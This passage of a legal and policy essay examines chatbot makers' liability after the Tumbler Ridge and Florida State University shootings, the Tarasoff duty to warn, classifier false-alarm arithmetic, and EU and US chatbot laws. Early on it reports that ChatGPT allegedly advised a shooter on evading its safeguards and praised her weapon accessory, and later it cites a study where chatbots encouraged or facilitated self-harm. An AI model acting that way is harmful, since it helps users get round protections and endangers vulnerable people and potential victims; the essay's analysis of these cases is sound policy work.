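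This order determines who may read the logs, but not whether OpenAI had a duty to anyone. The dates of the conversations will be important. *Mother Jones* reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on evading its safeguards and had praised a weapon accessory she had made. If those exchanges took place on the first account before the ban, they bear on what reviewers could have known in June 2025. If they took place on the second account, they can't show that the reviewers made a mistake, but they would suggest faults in the model's training and in OpenAI's search for returning users.

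### Florida State University

The evidence about what OpenAI knew is quite different in the Florida case. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT, according to prosecutors' records cited in News4JAX's *Florida attorney general targets OpenAI over ChatGPT’s role in FSU campus shooting* (2026).

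A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that he said Ikner had asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition and when more people would be on campus. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

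The comparison is vivid but not much use in court, because ChatGPT can't stand trial, and to convict a company of assisting a murder, prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove that it intended to help. The state's subpoena is more practical, because the documents it covers could show who at OpenAI could call the police and under what rule. Prosecutors have demanded the company's policies on reporting possible crimes, the dates of any changes to them, and charts showing who was in charge at three points in 2024 and 2025.

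Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning imminent harm. She claims that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to do so. She says OpenAI should have built a product that flagged such conversations for human review and alerted a person when the police might need to investigate. A survivor filed a separate suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

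Joshi can argue that the 13,000 messages gave OpenAI an unusually full record of one man's thinking. OpenAI can reply that the worrying messages were scattered among thousands of others and look connected in hindsight. A classifier that scores each message separately may not flag a question about guns or about when a building is busy, because gun owners and students ask these questions too. Much of Joshi's claim therefore depends on whether OpenAI should have looked for patterns across conversations.

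OpenAI denies any wrongdoing in the FSU shooting, which it calls "this terrible crime", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting. The company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

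That argument addresses only part of Joshi's complaint. She also objects to the help she says ChatGPT gave, and a company can be responsible for what its own product does even if it has no duty to report its customers. Joshi could rely on the Florida rule about foreseeable risks that Judge Conway applied in the Character.AI case, although another judge does not have to apply it as Conway did. Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

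Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman is a separate consumer protection case. In September a federal judge sent it back to the state court where it began (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Tarasoff

Under American law, someone who learns that a stranger plans to hurt another person usually has no duty to warn the victim. In 1976 the California Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, considers whether courts should extend this exception to chatbot companies.

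Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police. Officers questioned him, found him rational, made him promise to avoid her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and after Poddar killed her, her parents sued.

The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. California wrote the duty into a statute in 1985. Therapists there can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that recognise no such duty.

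The duty in *Tarasoff* also covers a therapist who carelessly fails to notice a danger. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can rely mainly on what OpenAI's reviewers read, but Joshi needs a rule that also covers signs that nobody at the company read. But *Tarasoff* does not bind courts in Florida or British Columbia, and even a California judge might apply Canadian law to a shooting in Canada.

The facts are also a reminder that a call to the police may not be enough. Poddar's doctors made one, and Tarasoff still died.

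### The case for extending the duty

Lior argues that the duty in *Tarasoff* depends on special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it, and that both could arise outside therapy. A chatbot company may hold messages that no relative, teacher or doctor has seen. It already runs classifiers and employs reviewers, so in a case like Tumbler Ridge it could give a warning without starting to monitor anyone.

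She also thinks the duty might be easier to apply to a company than to a therapist, because therapists must break a professional promise of confidentiality to warn a victim, while the law protects conversations with chatbots much less. A negligence claim of this kind would also let courts examine a human decision, such as the choice not to call the police, without deciding the disputed question of whether ChatGPT is a defective product.

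The argument about confidentiality is the weakest of these, because people can expect privacy in a conversation even when the law gives it little protection. ELIZA's users had no legal privilege either, but they were indignant when Weizenbaum proposed to examine what they had typed. A better argument is that even a strong right to privacy can give way when a life is at risk, as it does in therapy.

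### The case against

A chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users. Therapists have trained for years, meet their patients and can ask another question when an answer worries them, yet Lior points out that even they find violence hard to predict. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be joking, writing a novel or using a false name. Companies can partly make up for this by consulting experts, as OpenAI now does, but the experts still see only the text.

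Often a company has no specific person to warn. Poddar had named his victim, but someone who writes about violence in general may not have chosen one. The company could then notify only the police, who would have to work out which of many places to protect. Some courts have required a close connection between the danger and a particular victim, while others have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable.

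A duty to warn raises a more serious privacy problem for OpenAI than for a therapist, because a therapist has a few dozen patients while more than a billion people use ChatGPT, for everything from tax questions to marital troubles. Researchers can count topics without reading anyone's messages, but somebody has to read them before deciding to call the police. Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance and give governments access to what the companies find. In the United States, this might breach the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches and can also apply to private companies that search on the government's behalf.

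Some people would also stop asking for help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them because he can't face telling a doctor. If he expects the police to come, he may tell nobody, and the chatbot can't calm him or persuade him to see someone. A therapist's duty to warn carries the same risk, and most states have accepted it. But patients usually learn the limits of confidentiality from a therapist who can explain how rarely they matter, while a chatbot user might learn about them from a news story about a police raid.

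A duty to warn could also lead to too many reports. A company would face a lawsuit if it stayed silent about a killer, but would probably pay very little for reporting a harmless user. It would therefore save money by reporting whenever it was in doubt, leaving the police and the users to deal with the consequences.

### How many false alarms

An invented example shows how large that problem could be. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 10,000 of them dangerous. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. These would be excellent results, since even trained therapists struggle with this task.

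The classifier flags 9,000 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,990,000 users who are not dangerous, which is 999,990 people. Only about 0.9 per cent of flagged users are therefore dangerous. If the company reported every flag, police would visit about 111 innocent people for each dangerous one.

The result is so poor because dangerous users are rare, far rarer in this example than users who show signs of suicidal planning. With only ten dangerous users per million, even a tiny error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than true ones.

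Human review can remove most false alarms. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly judge 1 per cent of the innocent ones to be dangerous. The company would then report 7,200 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so 42 per cent of its reports would be right. At ten minutes per account, the reviews would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for about 90 people. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would have to read the private conversations of a million innocent people.

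The company could also raise the classifier's threshold, so that it flags only conversations that look more dangerous. Suppose it then catches half of the dangerous users and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. The table compares the four possible procedures.

| Procedure | Dangerous users reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are right | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
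| Report every flag | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| Review, then report | 7,200 | about 10,000 | 42% | 2,800 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 5,000 | about 10,000 | 33% | 5,000 |
| Higher threshold, then review | 4,000 | about 100 | 98% | 6,000 |

Both measures spare innocent people, but they also miss more dangerous ones. The last row also understates false alarms. The innocent people who set off a strict classifier are the ones who sound most dangerous, so reviewers would probably misjudge more than 1 per cent of them.

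The number of innocent people the police should visit to find one who is dangerous can't be calculated, and it depends partly on what happens during a visit. A conversation at the door with a trained officer is a modest intrusion, but armed officers who burst in on a confused teenager could cause a death when the report to the police was meant to prevent one.

These numbers are a good reason not to send every automatic flag to the police, but they are a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision in June 2025. The classifier had already passed Van Rootselaar's account to human reviewers, some of whom reportedly wanted to call the police. Her account should therefore be compared with others that worried reviewers as much. If there were 20 such accounts in a year, OpenAI could have reported them all with little harm to anyone's privacy. Its caution would be easier to defend if there were 20,000 and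 almost none of those users went on to hurt anyone.

### A narrower duty

Lior favours a limited duty that begins when an automated system flags a conversation as potentially dangerous. It may be better to start the duty later, once a human reviewer has concluded from the conversation that the user is seriously dangerous. That would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs' account is right, and it would not require the company to read more conversations than it already does. The test should be how serious and credible the danger is. Requiring that violence also be imminent would exclude many people who are months away from acting.

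A company also has options between staying silent and calling the police. It can stop the model from discussing weapons with a particular user, make it harder for that user to return after a ban, or ask an expert to review the account again a month later. Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact, which might be particularly useful when they are a danger to themselves. A relative named as the contact may know whether a threat is serious, but may also be the intended victim, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

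A company could avoid a duty that depends on human review by reviewing less, which is the main weakness of such a duty. Lior expects courts to reject this wilful blindness now that companies know serious harm can occur. To do so, courts would have to decide how hard a company must look, a question Joshi's suit raises directly. A sensible rule would require companies to look for repeated signs of planning across one user's conversations and have a person read the few accounts where those signs build up. OpenAI could then still be liable for missing an obvious pattern, but not for failing to guess the purpose of a single question about when a building is busy.

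## Laws that look beyond the stated purpose

Most lawsuits over chatbots apply existing law, but legislators have also been writing new statutes. These differ most in what makes a company subject to them. Some duties depend on what the maker says its product is for, some on how a reasonable maker should expect people to use it, and some on what the product can do. A company can easily change how it describes a product, but it can't escape a law based on the product's abilities without changing the product.

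### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines both the use a maker states and the misuse it should expect. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, other statements and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. A pupil who confides in a homework program is misusing it in this sense, though the word implies no blame, as in ISO/IEC's guide.

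Under the Act, a system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is "high-risk", and foreseeable misuse matters only if it is. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as school admissions, recruitment and credit scoring, unless an exemption applies. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, describe them in the instructions and take them into account when designing human oversight.

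The high-risk rules require a company that sells exam-grading software to plan for teachers who accept its grades without reading the essays, but they do not require a chatbot company to plan for people who fall in love with its chatbot, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly because the Act defines a general-purpose system by its ability to serve many purposes, but defines high risk mainly by the company's intended purpose. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggests that companies could use this gap to argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it.

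The European Commission takes a stricter view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many companies advertise general-purpose systems for recruitment, legal research and government decisions, all of which overlap with the list of high-risk uses.

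This would stop companies from using small print to contradict their marketing, but the outcome would still depend on what they say. Nearly every general chatbot could count as high-risk because an employer might use it to sort job applications, while a chatbot sold only for friendship could be left out. The draft is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

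The Act does allow responsibility to pass to someone else who changes a system's purpose. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment tool can take on the provider's duties. But the Act's definition of a "deployer", the person or organisation using a system, excludes private use, so nobody takes on new duties when a teenager uses a tutoring chatbot as a confidant.

### What applies in December 2026

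The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change other parts of the timetable, and it added a new ban.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, for example on exploiting a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
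| Duties for makers of general-purpose models, including risk assessment for the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
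| High-risk duties for uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model.

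In December 2026, the new ban on intimate images is in force, but the high-risk rules on foreseeable misuse do not yet bind anyone. The ban covers a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without much technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Authorities must consider foreseeable misuse when judging the safeguards, including foreseeable attempts to get round them. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

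xAI's rule against pornographic pictures of real people would therefore not be enough to protect it under this ban. The company would have to show that its filters and other measures matched the state of the art and prevented such images or made them sufficiently unlikely. But the part of the ban that protects adults covers only realistic pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that users obtained from Grok would fall outside it.

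### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, while the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive determines when an injured person can claim compensation. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

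Under the new Directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in Europe. But the Directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a company could argue that a harmful reply is only information. The claimant would answer that the fault lies in the software that composed it. Judge Conway drew a similar line between Character.AI's app and the ideas its characters expressed, and European courts may find this distinction just as hard to apply.

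A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The company's description is therefore evidence about safety, but it does not limit which uses the court examines.

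If the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage along with the defect, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it altogether. A company could still argue that a user lied to get past a safeguard, as OpenAI may in Raine v. OpenAI. If a third person contributed to the damage, the company still owes the victim the full amount but may be able to recover some of it from that person.

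A company can't exclude or limit this liability by contract. If it could, every manufacturer would put an exclusion in its terms, and a customer would have less protection than a bystander who had never seen those terms. OpenAI's usual liability limit of $100 or a year's payments would not affect a claim under the Directive.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The damage can be death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, but loneliness or disappointment alone does not count. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers help with the problem of proof that Ramakrishnan raised about American negligence law.

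A chatbot launched before December 2026 stays under the old rules until it is substantially modified. The Directive then treats it as a new product, even if the change came through a software update. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a substantial modification, but courts will have to decide whether smaller changes in a chatbot's behaviour do.

### California's test of ability and New York's test of design

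American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as companions. New York passed the first such law as part of its 2025 budget, and it took effect that November. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance because it can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The maker does not have to advertise it as a friend. The law makes three exceptions:

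- bots used only for customer service, a company's own operations, productivity and analysis of source material, internal research or technical help;
- video game characters that keep to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

On a natural reading, the word "only" in the first exception makes ChatGPT a companion chatbot in California, because many people use it for office work but they also use it for much else. However, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, warns that the exceptions may exclude mainstream chatbots. It adds that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after the industry obtained changes such as the exceptions for games and speakers.

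A company that offers a companion chatbot in California has these main duties:

- tell users that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services;
- tell users it knows to be minors that it is an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content;
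- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The crisis protocol is probably the most useful of these duties. JCOTS cites a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4 per cent of the time, and in almost a tenth of cases they encouraged or facilitated it. The group was small and chosen for having been harmed, so the study can't show how often this happens to other users, but it shows the kind of failure that a protocol should prevent. The reminder is much weaker, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot for forty minutes every night will never see one.

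New York's law applies to systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking emotional questions the user did not invite, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to help, and tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. These duties apply to adults as well as minors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

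New York's definition is harder to evade than one based on advertising, because engineers leave evidence of what they designed. But it may not cover a general chatbot that waits for the user to raise personal matters, however many people confide in it. This gap is serious because research by Britain's AI Security Institute, which JCOTS cites, found that people who sought emotional support from AI mostly used general-purpose chatbots, and only 5 per cent used products marketed for companionship.

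There is still some reason to treat companion products separately. In a study of simulated mental health emergencies among adolescents, also cited by JCOTS, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for companion chatbots. The companions were more dangerous per conversation, but general-purpose chatbots have far more conversations, so a law that covered only companions would miss most of the use.

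By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and several had followed California's model.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people bring product liability claims over AI in federal court. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an article by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, says the bill would require developers to warn of foreseeable risks. When a system caused harm, its developer would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. A company that deployed someone else's system would be liable only if it substantially changed the system without permission or deliberately misused it against its intended purpose.

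Manufacturers usually do not have to warn of obvious dangers, but the bill would presume that a risk from AI is not obvious to anyone under 18. A company could not simply assume, for example, that a 15-year-old knew not to rely on a chatbot in a crisis.

Public Knowledge doubts that the bill is necessary, since existing product law may already cover these harms. That is possible, but California courts have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product, and a federal statute could settle that nationwide. The bill has made little visible progress. The federal proposals JCOTS reviewed in August 2026 did not include it. By then, the KIDS Act, a broader bill on children's online safety, had passed the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks after three hours.

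### Rules that make companies find out and report

A law based on the uses a company should expect works better if the company has to check how people use its chatbot. Otherwise, as Ramakrishnan warned, the threat of liability can discourage it from checking.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require companies to collect and review experience from actual use and to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents, but other chatbot companies have no general duty under the Act to find out whether people use their products for comfort.

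From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their protocols. The count alone will be hard to interpret, because referrals could double if a company had more users, more users in distress or a better classifier. Regulators would learn more from the share of users referred and from tests of how many at-risk users the system missed.

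Two bills the Virginia legislature sent to JCOTS for study show what stronger rules might look like. One would require large chatbot companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or severe psychiatric emergency they knew was linked to their product. The other would require companies to publish their safety test findings and an anonymised list of incidents. Outsiders could then check a company's assurances before anyone was hurt and use the incident reports to see what the tests had missed, though neither bill would record deaths the company never heard about.

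Regulators can also demand information from companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies tested and monitored their chatbots "when acting as companions", limited children's use and told parents about the risks. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement and enforced their own age rules.

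The wording fits unplanned use well because it covers chatbots by the role they play, not the category in which their makers sell them. But the inquiry has so far produced little public information. JCOTS described it eleven months later without mentioning any findings, charges or final report. Such studies can be slow. The FTC ordered social media companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The chatbot orders may already have pushed companies to examine their own products, and they put companies on notice that chatbots sold for other purposes can act as companions.

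### A homework helper that teenagers confide in

A hypothetical company sells a homework helper for pupils aged 13 to 17. The advertisements show algebra and essays, and the terms forbid using it for emotional support. The program stores each pupil's earlier sessions so it can return to what they found difficult. After a few months, the company's logs show that many pupils talk to the program late at night about loneliness, and some mention self-harm.

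| Law | Does it apply? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Probably not | Helping pupils to learn is not a listed use |
| AI Act, notice that it is an AI | Yes, unless this is obvious | Pupils talk directly to it |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if a defect causes a recognised injury | It is software, and the use is foreseeable |
| California's SB 243 | Probably | It can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
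| New York's companion law | Probably not | It does not ask emotional questions uninvited |
| AI LEAD Act | It would, if Congress passed it | The risk is foreseeable |

The Commission's draft guidelines treat a program as high-risk if it helps to determine final grades, but not if it gives pupils feedback as they learn or if pupils choose to use it for their own informal learning. If the company added a report that teachers used for grading, the helper would become high-risk, and the company would have to consider foreseeable misuse. That could include the conversations about self-harm, although they would be just as dangerous without the report.

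A small change could also bring the helper under New York's law. Suppose the company programmed it to open each session with "How are you feeling about tomorrow's exam?" and to follow up on the answers. A good tutor might ask the same question, but combined with the program's memory, it could make the helper look designed for a relationship. The company might then remove the question to avoid the law and leave the late-night conversations unchanged.

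SB 243 is the most direct answer, because it would require the company to have a crisis protocol even though the company sells a tutor. The company might argue that the tutor is used only for productivity, but its logs would be evidence against that. Since it sells the tutor to teenagers, it could hardly deny knowing that its users are minors.

The Directive would matter if a pupil suffered a recognised injury. The ban on emotional support would not excuse a defect, and the logs would be strong evidence that the company could foresee this use. A court would still have to decide what a safe tutor should do when a pupil mentions self-harm, and whether a safer program would have prevented the injury.

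### Objections

Strict rules may lead companies to shut young people out. In 2025, Newsom vetoed another California bill, which would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not have harmful conversations. No company can guarantee that about a language model, so the safest response would have been to exclude everyone under 18. Public Knowledge also objects to the GUARD Act, a federal bill that it reads as closing nearly all chatbots to minors. But JCOTS describes the bill's ban as covering only AI companions, which the bill defines separately.

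The objection is strong against outright bans, which may deprive a pupil of help with algebra as well as a risky confidant. It is much weaker against crisis referrals and notices, which leave the product available. Public Knowledge itself approves of a separate, safer version for teenagers. It also argues that a ban lets companies neglect the safety of adults.

Age checks can be easy to evade or can intrude on users' privacy. JCOTS lists three methods: asking for a date of birth, estimating age from behaviour and examining a document such as a driving licence. Children can easily lie about their date of birth. Estimating age from behaviour may require software to analyse private conversations, and checking documents can link an adult's legal name to what that person tells a chatbot about a marriage or an illness. SB 243 avoids requiring age checks by imposing its extra duties only when a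 company knows that a user is a minor, but this gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by protecting everyone. California and New York both require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help whatever their age, and adults lose little from this. Sexual content is harder, because a rule for everyone would also keep it from adults who want it and may lawfully have it.

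The broadest objection is that the maker of a general tool cannot plan for everything people might do with it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because writing a children's story and deciding on a loan carry different risks. They recommend regulating particular uses and their effects. Their argument is a good reason to doubt a general duty to make a model safe, but a weaker objection to duties about specific harms that companies already know about, such as those involving suicide or intimate images. Laws based on foreseeability also do not require a company to predict every use.

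The objection is strongest for developers who release a model for anyone to download and run. They can't watch the conversations, change the model on other people's computers or add a crisis message later, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Public Knowledge fears that the AI LEAD Act would expose small open-source teams to claims that only large companies could afford. The European laws make some allowance for this. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, and under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the corrections that can reasonably be expected of a company depend partly on how it releases its system.
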